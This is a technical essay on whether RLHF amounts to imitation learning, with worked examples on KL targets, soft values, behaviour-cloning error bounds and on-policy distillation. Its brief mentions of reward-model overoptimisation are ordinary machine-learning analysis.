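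Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured large KL distances from the initial model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained small reward models on labels from a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement, then optimised language models against the small ones using best-of-n or PPO. Best-of-n with n = 60,000 reached about 10 nats. PPO moved much further in KL for a comparable amount of optimisation, because each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, whereas best-of-n always searches near the initial model. PPO's KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty, and levelled off under a strong one. The penalty's effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early.

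Most of the PPO runs in that work had no KL penalty, so they had no target policy of the form π_ref·exp(r/β), and how far the policy moved depended on how long the run lasted. A measured distance can show that the policy is no longer close to the chosen responses, but not that it has reached the target.

In these experiments, the gold score first rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased, which matters for safety. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the early rise as proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. If that held up to 10 nats, a model that stopped at 0.19 nats would get about a seventh of the improvement available at 10. This would be a practical reason not to stop at the chosen distribution, however one classifies the method.

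### Copying the chosen responses on purpose

Supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen responses imitates them directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* includes this method as a baseline and calls it Preferred-FT. It is behaviour cloning with the chosen responses as demonstrations, and by the bound above it should barely change a model that wrote both responses in each comparison.

Experiments by Xiao and colleagues allow a rough comparison. For TL;DR and for Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, they fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on the chosen responses to get a reference model. They then trained that model further with several preference methods and asked GPT-4 which of two responses was better. The DPO-trained model beat the reference model in 71.22% of judgements on TL;DR and 69.32% on Anthropic-HH, so the information in the rejected responses helped a good deal.

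Their own method, direct imitation learning (DIL), aims at the chosen distribution by reverse KL. The reward that makes π_chosen the target at β = 1 is again log(π_chosen/π_ref), so the problem is to estimate this ratio from data. A standard technique, least-squares importance fitting, finds the function ρ that minimises

½·E_ref[ρ(y)²] − E_chosen[ρ(y)].

For each response, the derivative is π_ref(y)·ρ(y) − π_chosen(y), so the minimum is at ρ = π_chosen/π_ref. DIL writes ρ as π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the ratio between the model in training and the reference model. This removes the need for a reward model and for reinforcement learning. The loss for one comparison is

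−π_θ(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) + ½·(π_θ(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))².

The first term raises the probability of the chosen response and the second lowers that of the rejected one. There is no β to tune.

The method departs from its stated aim in the second term, which should average over samples from the reference model. DIL uses rejected responses as stand-ins, which Xiao and colleagues say is acceptable and works well empirically. In the worked example, the rejected distribution is (0.197, 0.333, 0.469), the mirror image of the chosen one. With this substitution, the loss is lowest at ρ = π_chosen/π_rejected, which is (2.38, 1, 0.42), while the correct ratios are (1.41, 1, 0.59).

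No language model can have the fitted ratios. A model's probabilities add up to 1, so its ratios to the reference model must average 1 under the reference model, but the fitted ratios average 1.27. Minimising the loss under that constraint gives the model (0.660, 0.255, 0.085), while the RLHF target at β = 1 is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). In this example, the method designed to imitate the chosen distribution overshoots it and ends up almost exactly at the RLHF target. The closeness is partly luck, since the numbers depend on the rewards and the reference model, but the overshoot results from using losers to represent average responses.

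The reported results are consistent with overshooting. GPT-4 preferred DIL's responses to the chosen responses in 60.25% of judgements on TL;DR and 65.02% on Anthropic-HH. An exact copy of the chosen distribution would score 50% with any judge, because both responses would come from the same distribution. Sampling the model at a low temperature, which favours its most probable responses, could account for part of the excess. The six other preference methods in the comparison also scored above 50% on both datasets, from 51.37% for a variant of DPO on TL;DR to 63.39% for CPO on Anthropic-HH.

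DIL was also trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, and tested on six general benchmarks. It had the highest reported score on all six when starting from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and on four when starting from Mistral 7B. The clearest difference from DPO was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Llama model solved 46.32% before preference training, 38.67% after DPO and 48.98% after DIL.

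Xiao and colleagues attribute the gains partly to how the probability of the chosen responses changes during training. In their plots for the Mistral model, this probability falls under DPO and under SimPO, a related method, and falls least under DIL. Learning to imitate the chosen responses should make them more probable, but training toward the RLHF target can make them less probable. In the worked example, the average log-probability of a chosen response is −1.10 under the reference model and −1.14 under the target at β = 1.

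DIL is thus good evidence that imitation learning can suggest useful training losses, but it gives little reason to think that the resulting models reproduce the chosen responses.

### An ideal language model as the demonstrator

The imitation reading is more defensible if the demonstrator is a distribution that the labellers have in mind. Preferences might be evidence about that distribution, rather than a filter applied to samples from the reference model.

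Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) develop this idea in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. They suppose that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution p over responses and prefers a to b with probability p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)), which is the Bradley-Terry model with reward log p. They prove that the loss of a reward model r is lowest when exp(r) is proportional to p, as long as every pair has some chance of being sampled, so on this account the reward model learns a probability distribution.

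In a toy test of this idea, each "response" is a number between −10 and 10, and the annotator's distribution has a narrow peak at −2.5 and a broader one at 2.5. A small network trained on 32,768 simulated comparisons between uniformly drawn numbers recovered both peaks. The distribution of the chosen numbers would be much flatter than the annotator's. The uniform distribution has a density of 0.05, so the density of the chosen numbers can be at most 0.1, while the annotator's narrow peak rises to about 0.64.

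One can collect samples from such a distribution, though not by ordinary labelling. Dumoulin and colleagues cite psychologists who ran a sampling algorithm in which human subjects chose whether to keep the current item or move to a proposed one. A version of this procedure would draw samples from the RLHF target. A labeller would compare two responses from the reference model, keep the winner, and compare it with a fresh response from the same model, repeating this process and recording the current winner after each comparison.

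In the long run the recorded winners follow the target policy at β = 1, if the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model. To see why, suppose that the current winner already follows the target. The probability that it is y and then loses to z is π*(y)·π_ref(z)·σ(r(z) − r(y)), which is proportional to

π_ref(y)·π_ref(z)·exp(r(y) + r(z)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))).

Swapping y and z leaves this unchanged, so a change from y to z is as likely as a change from z to y, and the distribution stays the same. In the worked example, the share of A among the winners is 0.469 after one comparison, 0.548 after two, 0.594 after three and about 0.66 after ten, approaching the target's 0.665. A standard comparison dataset stops after the first comparison, so the target at β = 1 could be the source of a dataset, but not of the one RLHF teams collect. For a smaller β, the labeller would also have to be more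 decisive than the fitted rewards imply.

*Beyond RLHF* turns the same thought into a theory of alignment as distribution learning. It posits an ideal language model, written π_ideal here to keep it apart from the RLHF target, and assumes that

P(a beats b) = π_ideal(a|x)^γ / (π_ideal(a|x)^γ + π_ideal(b|x)^γ).

The positive number γ sets how strongly differences in the ideal model's probabilities affect the labellers' choices. The aim of training is then to learn π_ideal, and "reward" is only a name for γ·log π_ideal.

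The paper derives three training objectives from this assumption. The first fits the language model to the preferences directly, as DPO does. The second trains a reward model, then trains the language model to match the preferences the reward model predicts. The third minimises the reverse KL to the reward model's estimate of the ideal model. For each objective, the paper proves that the forward KL from the ideal model to the learned one shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of comparisons. The proofs assume that the set of candidate models is finite and contains the ideal one, that rewards are bounded, and that the compared responses cover the ideal model's behaviour well enough. They also leave out the KL penalty.

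RLHF itself isn't quite one of the three. Under the paper's assumption, its target is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)·π_ideal(y|x)^(γ/β),

so the reference model remains as an extra factor. Take γ = β = 1, an ideal model of (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), and a reference model that prefers worse responses, at (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The RLHF target is then (0.343, 0.379, 0.278). The ideal model gives A most often, but the fully trained RLHF model would give B most often, and more comparisons wouldn't help. Lowering β makes the reference model matter less, but as β approaches zero the target puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. *Beyond RLHF* calls this the dilemma of RLHF. In its toy experiment, the error of RLHF levelled off above zero as the data grew, even with the best β selected for each sample size, while the error of the reverse-KL method kept falling.

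The correction adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many responses. With the right weight on this bonus and no KL penalty, the optimum is π_ideal. In practice, the paper also keeps the KL penalty, so the optimum is a blend of the ideal and reference models. On TL;DR, GPT-4 preferred the corrected method's summaries to human-written ones in 73.0% of cases with the smaller Pythia model and 84.0% with the larger one. The corresponding figures for ordinary RLHF were 72.0% and 82.0%. These differences are small, given standard deviations of about one percentage point over three runs.

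Removing the reference model works less well. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. At a learning rate where RLHF with a KL penalty performs well, every model soon began to exploit errors in the reward model. At lower rates, training was stable for the smallest and largest models, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its supervised starting point. When the smallest model improved, it improved about as much with the entropy bonus set to zero. These were single runs, so some of the variation between sizes may be chance. Still, the factor π_ref, which is a flaw if the aim is to recover an ideal model, seems to help when the reward model is imperfect.

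The central assumption also implies that labellers strongly prefer short answers, because a language model gives any particular long answer a low probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose that the ideal model gives each token a probability of 1/e on average. A 100-token answer is then e^50 times less probable than a 50-token one, and with γ at 0.1 labellers would prefer the shorter answer by about 148 to 1. Real labellers are unlikely to be so averse to length. Çağatan and Akgün found a related problem in training, where a model can increase the entropy bonus by writing more, and had to divide the bonus by the length of the response.

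Differences between labellers cause a further difficulty. Dumoulin and colleagues warn that a method that assumes one annotator may learn badly from a population with diverse views. If half the labellers like brief answers and half like thorough ones, it isn't obvious that their choices come from any single distribution.

Even so, this account of imitation is a stronger claim than that RLHF moves towards some policy that one can write down. The labellers' preferences define the ideal model independently of the training algorithm, and the assumption about how preferences depend on that model could be false. But the account has no demonstrator in the ordinary sense. The ideal model has never written a response, so "imitation" here means inferring how it would behave only from people's judgements of responses that another model wrote.

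### Behaviour that nobody has demonstrated

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who first scaled up the method, wanted to avoid relying on demonstrations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they list as their first requirement a way to solve tasks for which people "can only *recognize* the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". They note that the obvious alternatives, imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning, don't apply directly when a person can't perform the task, for instance when a robot has many joints and a body very unlike a human's.

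"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes how a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about an hour of human feedback, without any example of a backflip. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot's behavior. A reward model learned from these comparisons while reinforcement learning trained the robot on the current reward model. Early in training, the better clip in a pair can only have been the less clumsy of two failures, so a policy that copied the preferred clips perfectly would still have failed.

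*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) draws the same contrast. A policy that imitates a human expert well can match the expert's performance, and learning a reward from feedback is a way to exceed it. But preferences convey only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time, and comparing clips teaches little when they all come from the same poor region of a game. The paper therefore combines preferences with demonstrations, much as the language-model pipeline does when supervised fine-tuning precedes RLHF.

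Whether an RLHF model surpasses its demonstrators is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the quality of the demonstrations and the reward model. There is some evidence that it can on TL;DR. *Beyond RLHF* reports runs in which GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 72.0% of the time with Pythia 2.8B and 82.0% with Pythia 6.9B. A model that wrote exactly as those people did would have scored 50%.

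## Whose states does the final objective train on?

RLHF trains a model on prefixes it writes itself, whereas behaviour cloning trains it on prefixes somebody else wrote. This difference comes from the direction of the KL divergence and holds for any target policy. DAgger also trains on the learner's states, but it has an expert that supplies the right action in each state, while RLHF has only a reward model, which scores finished responses.

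### One sum over two sets of prefixes

Write s_t for the state at step t, which is the prompt plus the first t − 1 tokens of the response. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of a ratio of two such probabilities is a sum over tokens:

log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x)) = Σ_t log(π(y_t|s_t)/π*(y_t|s_t)).

Now average both sides over responses that the learner π writes. The left side becomes the reverse KL. On the right, suppose that the learner has reached the prefix s_t. It picks the next token with probabilities π(·|s_t), so the average log ratio at that prefix is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. The result is the chain rule for KL divergence:

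KL(π‖π*) = E_π[Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t)‖π*(·|s_t))].

The outer average is over prefixes that the learner itself generates, so its behavior after a prefix it never generates does not affect that average.

Forward KL splits in the same way, with the two policies swapped:

KL(π*‖π) = E_π*[Σ_t KL(π*(·|s_t)‖π(·|s_t))].

In supervised fine-tuning, the people or models that wrote the dataset take the place of π*, so the sum runs over the dataset's prefixes. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to compare two ways of copying a teacher model. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's responses minimises forward KL, while training it on scores of its own responses minimises reverse KL.

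Reversing the KL divergence over whole responses therefore changes both which prefixes the model trains on and the direction of the KL at each prefix. An algorithm can also change only one of these. For example, DAgger with a logarithmic loss trains on the learner's prefixes but minimizes a forward KL at each one by raising the probability of the expert's action.

A fixed dataset sampled from a model stops matching that model's distribution once training changes the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a report from October 2025, describes fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-32B on its own responses. Because the data came from the model's own distribution, the expected update was zero at first. Yet at every practical learning rate the model became worse at following instructions. The lab's tentative explanation is that each finite batch differs a little from the full distribution,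 so the first updates change the model, and it then trains on prefixes written by its earlier version. RLHF avoids this by sampling new responses as the policy changes.

### The shortfall in value

By the identity derived earlier, a policy's objective falls short of the maximum by β·KL(π‖π*). The chain rule turns that shortfall into a sum over tokens. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, prove the corresponding result for KL-regularised reinforcement learning in general. In the notation used here, their lemma reads

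V*(x) − J(π) = β·E_π[Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t)‖π*(·|s_t))],

where J(π) is the average reward minus the KL penalty and V*(x) is the highest value that any policy can reach. The proof works forward from the first state. At each state, the gap between the best value and the learner's value equals β times the next-token KL there, plus the average gap at the next state. Adding these equations over all steps cancels the intermediate gaps.

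For a single response to a single prompt, the lemma and the chain rule give the same answer. The lemma also covers cases where something other than the model affects what happens next, such as a search tool or a person in a conversation. For example, the model controls whether it runs a search but not what the search returns.

Suppose a model can give a safe answer worth 1.2, or run a search that earns a reward of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. The reference model chooses each option half the time, and β is 1. Reweighting whole transcripts by exp(r), as in the single-response formula, would put 56% on searching. It would also make 88% of the searches succeed, which no policy can achieve. The correct calculation averages over the search results before taking the exponential. Searching is then worth 1, and the best policy searches 45% of the time.

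In an interactive setting, the best policy still has definite next-token probabilities in every state, even though it isn't simply the reference transcripts reweighted by reward. The lemma measures how far the learner's probabilities are from these in the states the learner reaches.

### Do errors compound with length?

The classical reason to care about which states a policy trains on is that a cloned policy's mistakes can lead to further mistakes. Suppose that a clone has a 0.0001 probability of making a mistake at each step in states the expert visits, that a task has T = 1,000 steps, and that each step done well earns one point. In the worst case, the clone never recovers from its first mistake and loses all the remaining points, so the expected loss is about 0.0001·T²/2, or 50 points. On a task twice as long, it would lose about 200.

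In DAgger, the expert labels the states that follow a mistake, so the learner can learn to recover. If a mistake never loses more than 5 points, the same error rate in the learner's own states loses about 0.5 points over 1,000 steps and 1 point over 2,000. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) cites these bounds, of order T² for cloning and order T for DAgger, where T is the number of steps, as a reason to train language-model agents on their own states. DAgger's bound depends on recovery being possible, and it is also of order T² if one mistake can lose all the remaining points.

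The contrast is weaker for RLHF because its reward is a single number for the whole response. If the reward is between 0 and 1, even an early mistake can lower it by at most 1. The clone's expected loss is then at most its chance of making any mistake, which is about 10% in the example and grows with T rather than T².

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge even the linear dependence. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that language models use, and assume that the set of candidate policies contains the expert. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss of reward is at most

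8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

Here R is the range of the total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of demonstrations. Response length doesn't appear in the bound, so with a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.015 for responses of any length. It is independent of length only if the number of candidates doesn't grow with length, which is a reasonable assumption when one network chooses every token.

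The proof relies on a symmetry between the expert and the learner. If both start in the same state, they pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree at some point is the same whichever of them is acting. A small error over the expert's complete runs therefore guarantees a small error over the learner's. The older analysis did not show this because it measured the error one step at a time.

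Language models sample tokens, so the bound for deterministic experts doesn't apply to them directly. For stochastic experts, Foster and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks as 1/√n in the worst case, instead of 1/n. With one reward per response, this bound still doesn't depend on response length. They also show that querying the expert online can't guarantee better rates for every set of policies, so any advantage must depend on the particular problem.

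Their experiments mostly agree. On a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the clone's loss barely changed as the episodes grew longer. But on a language task, a small transformer had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, and its clone did worse on longer sequences. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, since longer sequences seemed to need a more complex network, and the size of the expert's weights grew with sequence length.

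The assumption that the learner can represent the expert is hard to defend when a small model learns from a large one, or when any model learns from the whole internet. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that without this assumption, error can again grow with response length. They measure error as the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole responses. In their examples, the learner can represent a model within ε² of the expert, but next-token prediction picks one whose distance grows like ε²·T, where T is the response length, until it reaches a constant.

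Training on the learner's states doesn't remove this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that sums a separate loss for each step, including those of online imitation methods, can amplify the error by a factor of order T. A different statistical estimator avoids the problem in principle, but it requires a min-max optimisation that is impractical at scale. It isn't clear that their proof covers RLHF, whose objective also accounts for how each token changes later prefixes.

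There is some evidence that a learner's inability to represent the expert matters more than a shortage of data. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) trained policies on simulated control tasks in which the expert could see more than the learner. The cloned policies' error depended strongly on task length, and DAgger's depended on it less. Earlier work on similar tasks, with learners that could represent the expert, had found that error depended little on task length. These experiments used simulated bodies rather than language models, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

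Noise in the demonstrations is another reason to train on the learner's own states. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that tries to match a good expert from demonstrations in which noise replaces the expert's action with some fixed probability at each step. If that probability is 1%, only about one demonstration in 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps without noise. In the rest, an early noisy action can lead to states that the clean expert would never reach. They prove that the number of demonstrations cloning needs can grow exponentially with their length, whereas the number needed grows only polynomially for a method that asks the noisy expert what to do in the learner's own states.

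They tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with noise on 20% of steps, and on school mathematics problems, with a teacher sampled at a high temperature, which makes its choices erratic. Online distillation did much better than cloning on both tasks, and the two methods did about equally well when the teacher had no noise. The proof for experts that act at random assumes that the learner knows the noise, which would rarely be true in practice.

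For a language model, then, T² is a poor general argument against cloning. Better arguments are that the student may be unable to represent the teacher and that the teacher may make mistakes. Training on the learner's prefixes does not by itself give RLHF the guarantees of online methods, which all assume an expert that the learner can ask what to do next.

### What the target would do next

The target policy does have next-token probabilities. To find them, take a prefix s and add up the target's probabilities for every complete response that begins with it. Each response has probability π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z, and the reference probability of the prefix is a common factor, so

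π*(s) = π_ref(s)·exp(V*(s)/β)/Z,

where π*(s) and π_ref(s) are the probabilities that each policy writes s, and

V*(s) = β·log E_ref[exp(r/β) | s].

The average is over all the ways the reference model could finish the response. V*(s) is the soft value of the prefix. It equals the reward for a finished response and β·log Z for the bare prompt.

The probability that the target writes a next, once it has written s, is π*(sa)/π*(s). The Z's cancel, which leaves

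π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s)·exp((V*(sa) − V*(s))/β).

Zhou and colleagues give the same formula for the best policy in any KL-regularised problem. Compared with the reference model, this policy gives more probability to tokens that raise the soft value and less to tokens that lower it.

The formula is exact, but V* is hard to compute for the same reason as Z. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token response still has 10^250 possible continuations at its halfway point. The soft value also obeys a recursion,

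V*(s) = β·log Σ_a π_ref(a|s)·exp(V*(sa)/β),

which looks easier because it sums over only one token. But it needs the soft value after each of those tokens, and each of those depends on the tokens after it, so following the recursion to the end covers the same 10^250 continuations.

A small tree makes the difficulty concrete. Let β be 1 and let the reference model begin its response with one of two tokens:

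- A, with probability 0.99, which always ends with a reward of 1.
- B, with probability 0.01, which ends with a reward of 10 one time in a hundred and a reward of 0 otherwise.

On average, B looks like a bad choice. The reference model's responses that begin with B earn 0.1, and those that begin with A earn 1. But the exponential of 10 is about 22,026, so the soft value of B is

V*(B) = log(0.01·22,026 + 0.99·1) = 5.40,

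compared with V*(A) = 1. Adding the two branches gives Z = 0.99·e + 0.01·221.25 = 4.90, and therefore

π*(B) = 0.01·221.25/4.90 = 0.45.

The target begins with B 45% of the time. After B, it gives the good response 99.6% of the time. The reference model gives that response once in 10,000 attempts.

One can estimate V*(B) by sampling many continuations of B from the reference model and averaging the exponentials of their rewards. With 50 continuations, about 60% of such estimates would include no good response. They would put V*(B) at zero and the target's probability of B at 0.4%, which is lower than the reference model's. These estimates would be far off because they miss the few rare continuations that contribute nearly all of the true average.

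The tree also shows how much the choice of states matters. The table splits each divergence between the reference model and the target by prefix. In the reverse KL, the learner starts training as the reference model.

| Prefix | Contribution to reverse KL, on the learner's prefixes | Contribution to forward KL, on the target's prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the response | 0.546 | 1.395 |
| After B | 0.01 × 5.299 = 0.053 | 0.451 × 4.556 = 2.056 |
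| Total | 0.599 | 3.451 |

Only one continuation is possible after A, so that prefix contributes nothing to the KL. The two policies disagree most after B, but the learner reaches B only 1% of the time, so B accounts for 9% of the reverse KL. If the learner trained on the target's responses instead, B would account for 60% of the forward KL.

The reverse-KL total of 0.599 also agrees with the value lemma. The reference model has an average reward of 0.991 and no KL penalty, so its value is 0.599 below the best possible value, log Z = 1.590.

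### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation is the method closest to RLHF that is imitation in the ordinary sense, and its target is an actual language model. The student writes a response, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token after the student's own prefix. Two early versions from 2023 were Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD) and MiniLLM. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises GKD as training the student on sequences it has generated itself, with the teacher's feedback on them.

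*Finding the Evidence* (2026) derives the usual training rule from the chain rule above. The student treats

A_t = log π_T(y_t|s_t) − log π(y_t|s_t)

as the credit for token y_t, where π_T is the teacher. Training makes tokens with positive credit more probable and tokens with negative credit less probable. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the credit is 1.10. If the teacher would have given it only 0.02, the credit is −2.30.

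Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a question about how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, a larger model that answers correctly, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. DAgger's expert likewise judges only the next step, regardless of how the learner reached its current state.

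A teacher can also provide information about tokens the student didn't write. If the A/B tree had a teacher with the target's probabilities, comparing the full next-token distributions at the first prefix would show that B should have a probability of 0.45, even if the student had never sampled B. But the full comparison needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every prefix, so *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) keeps only 16 tokens per prefix, and Thinking Machines Lab uses only the token the student sampled.

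#### A reward at every token

On-policy distillation is also reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Thinking Machines Lab notes that changing one line of existing code can be enough to implement it, by replacing the reference model in the penalty with the teacher. With no other reward, the RLHF objective becomes −β·KL(π‖π_T), and maximising it means copying the teacher.

*An RL View of OPD* (2026) keeps the reference model and uses the teacher to define the reward. The objective gives each token a reward of log(π_T(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) and subtracts the usual penalty for moving away from π_ref. The two π_ref terms cancel, again leaving the reverse KL to the teacher.

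This form allows an exact comparison with RLHF. Suppose that the teacher is RLHF's own target. By the next-token formula, β times the reward for a token is

β·log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = V*(sa) − V*(s),

the change in soft value that the token causes. Over a whole response these changes add up to r(x,y) − β·log Z, since the soft value starts at β·log Z and ends at the reward. Distillation from the target and RLHF therefore give every response the same total reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. They differ in how they divide it among the tokens.

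In the tree, the token B gets a reward of 5.40 − 1.59 = 3.81. The good continuation then gets another 4.60, while the bad one gets −5.40. An outcome-only method uses only the final reward, and in the standard form that *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes, it gives every token in a response the same credit. A response that begins with B and ends badly gets a reward of 0, which is below the average of 0.991, so training makes B less probable along with the bad ending. The teacher would have rewarded B and penalised only the bad ending.

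#### Costs and results

Thinking Machines Lab quotes a comparison of two methods from the technical report on Qwen3, a family of open models. Both methods started from a student that had already trained on a teacher's responses. AIME'24 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Measure | No further training | With reinforcement learning | With on-policy distillation |
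|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 score | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond score | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU hours | Not reported | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher on both tests with about a tenth of the computing time. In its own replication, the lab first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 of a teacher's responses, which brought it to 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps. Extrapolating from a trend, the lab estimates that further fine-tuning would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. That would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computing as distillation, depending on whether one counts generating the teacher's responses. The lab didn't run the larger fine-tuning.

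A more controlled experiment started both methods from the same base model. The lab first trained that model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems for 70 steps. It then used the trained model as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model, which matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. The second run also used shorter responses and smaller batches, and the lab estimates that it took 50 to 100 times less computation overall.

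This is good evidence that a reward at every token carries more information than a reward at the end, but it isn't evidence that distillation can replace reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning produced the teacher. The lab interprets the result to mean that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a strategy, and that distillation is a shortcut once somebody has found one. The target policy in RLHF is like a strategy that nobody has found yet. If we had a model that could compute that policy's next-token probabilities, we would already have solved the problem RLHF is meant to solve.

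#### When the teacher is out of its depth

A teacher can give bad labels. DAgger assumes that the expert can give the right action in any state the learner reaches, but a language model used as the teacher may not have been trained on text like a weak student's half-finished mistake. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the student's outputs determine where the teacher has to give its probabilities, so the teacher needs to be reliable there.

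Di and colleagues collect reports that teachers become less useful on longer student-written prefixes, that some give higher average token rewards to wrong responses than to right ones, and that some reinforce repetitive or meaningless text. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, finds that a higher-scoring teacher isn't enough. The teacher must also reason in a way compatible with the student's and offer abilities that the student hasn't already met in training. A low reverse KL always means behaviour that the teacher finds probable, which is why Thinking Machines Lab calls it "unhackable". But if the teacher finds repetitive text probable after a bad prefix, the student can score well by repeating itself.

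In the full reverse KL, a token matters both for the mismatch at its own prefix and for the mismatches at the later prefixes it leads to. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* points out that common implementations also leave out the second effect, because they treat the sampled prefixes as fixed. With one teacher that the student can match exactly, this omission doesn't change the optimum, where every mismatch is zero.

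With two targets, whose states the objective trains on can matter a great deal. Di and colleagues suggest treating a penalty towards the reference model as a second teacher, and they show that minimising the average reverse KL to several teachers gives a normalised geometric mean of their distributions over whole responses. Suppose two equally weighted teachers each write an explanation 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time. They word their explanations differently, so the sum of √(p₁·p₂) over all explanations is 0.1, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each teacher gives an explanation when it does explain. The geometric mean then gives explanations a total weight of 0.9·0.1 = 0.09 and "I don't know" a weight of 0.1. After normalising, the best student writes "I don't know" 53% of the time, compared with 10% for each teacher.

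The overlap in wording shrinks as explanations get longer. An overlap of 98% per token falls to about 10% after 114 tokens. Di and colleagues identify the same weakness in the reverse-KL target, which can favour a wrong beginning in long responses. A student that matched the two teachers one token at a time, ignoring later tokens, would begin an explanation 90% of the time. Thinking Machines Lab also ignores later tokens, and reports that accounting for them, though more mathematically correct, didn't improve its results.

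## Does matching the target bring exploration and premature convergence?

Unlike in behaviour cloning, a learner trained by reverse KL must find good responses itself. If it settles on a narrow set of responses before it finds better ones, it has converged prematurely. But a policy can also be narrow because it matches a narrow target, which isn't a failure of training. The two causes need different remedies. More exploration can't broaden a policy whose target is narrow. That requires a broader target, which doesn't help with responses that the policy never samples.

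### Learning only from sampled responses

The difficulty is visible in the gradient of the reverse KL. Write θ for the model's weights and ∇ for the derivative with respect to them. By the product rule, and because ∇π_θ = π_θ·∇log π_θ,

∇KL(π_θ‖π*) = E_πθ[log(π_θ(y)/π*(y))·∇log π_θ(y)] + E_πθ[∇log π_θ(y)].

The second average is always zero, since the probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are. Substituting the formula for π* into the first average and multiplying by −β gives the gradient of the RLHF objective J:

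∇J = E_πθ[(r(y) − β·log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) − b)·∇log π_θ(y)].

This is the ordinary reinforcement learning policy gradient, with the KL penalty subtracted from the reward. The substitution makes b equal to β·log Z, but any constant gives the same average gradient because E_πθ[∇log π_θ(y)] is zero. Training programs often set b to the batch average, so they don't need to compute Z.

In practice, the program replaces E_πθ with an average over a batch of sampled responses. A response outside the batch contributes nothing to this average. Its probability may still change, because probabilities must add up to one and all responses share the same network, but its reward does not affect that change.

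In the A/B tree from the previous section, A is common and earns 1. The good response begins with B and earns 10, but the reference model produces it only once in 10,000 attempts. A batch of 16 responses from the reference model contains it with probability 0.0016, or about 1 in 625. If someone could supply 16 responses from the target instead, the batch would contain it with probability 0.9999, because the target gives that response 45% of the time. A model trained to imitate those responses would not need to find the good one through exploration.

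About 85% of the reference model's batches contain only A. Every response in them earns the same reward, so subtracting the batch average leaves nothing to learn from. Nearly all the other batches contain B with a bad ending, which pushes the policy towards A.

Larger batches reduce the noise, but even the exact gradient starts badly. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score, or logit, for each complete response, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The derivative of the objective with respect to a logit is the response's probability times the amount by which its penalised reward exceeds the average. At the start, the penalty is zero and the average reward is 0.991.

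| Response | Probability | Reward | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0089 |
| B, good ending | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.0009 |
| B, bad ending | 0.0099 | 0 | −0.0098 |

The good response beats the average by 9 points and A beats the average by only 0.009, but the gradient on A's logit is about ten times as large because A is 9,900 times as probable. A small step along this gradient raises both logits, but it raises A's more, so the good response becomes less probable.

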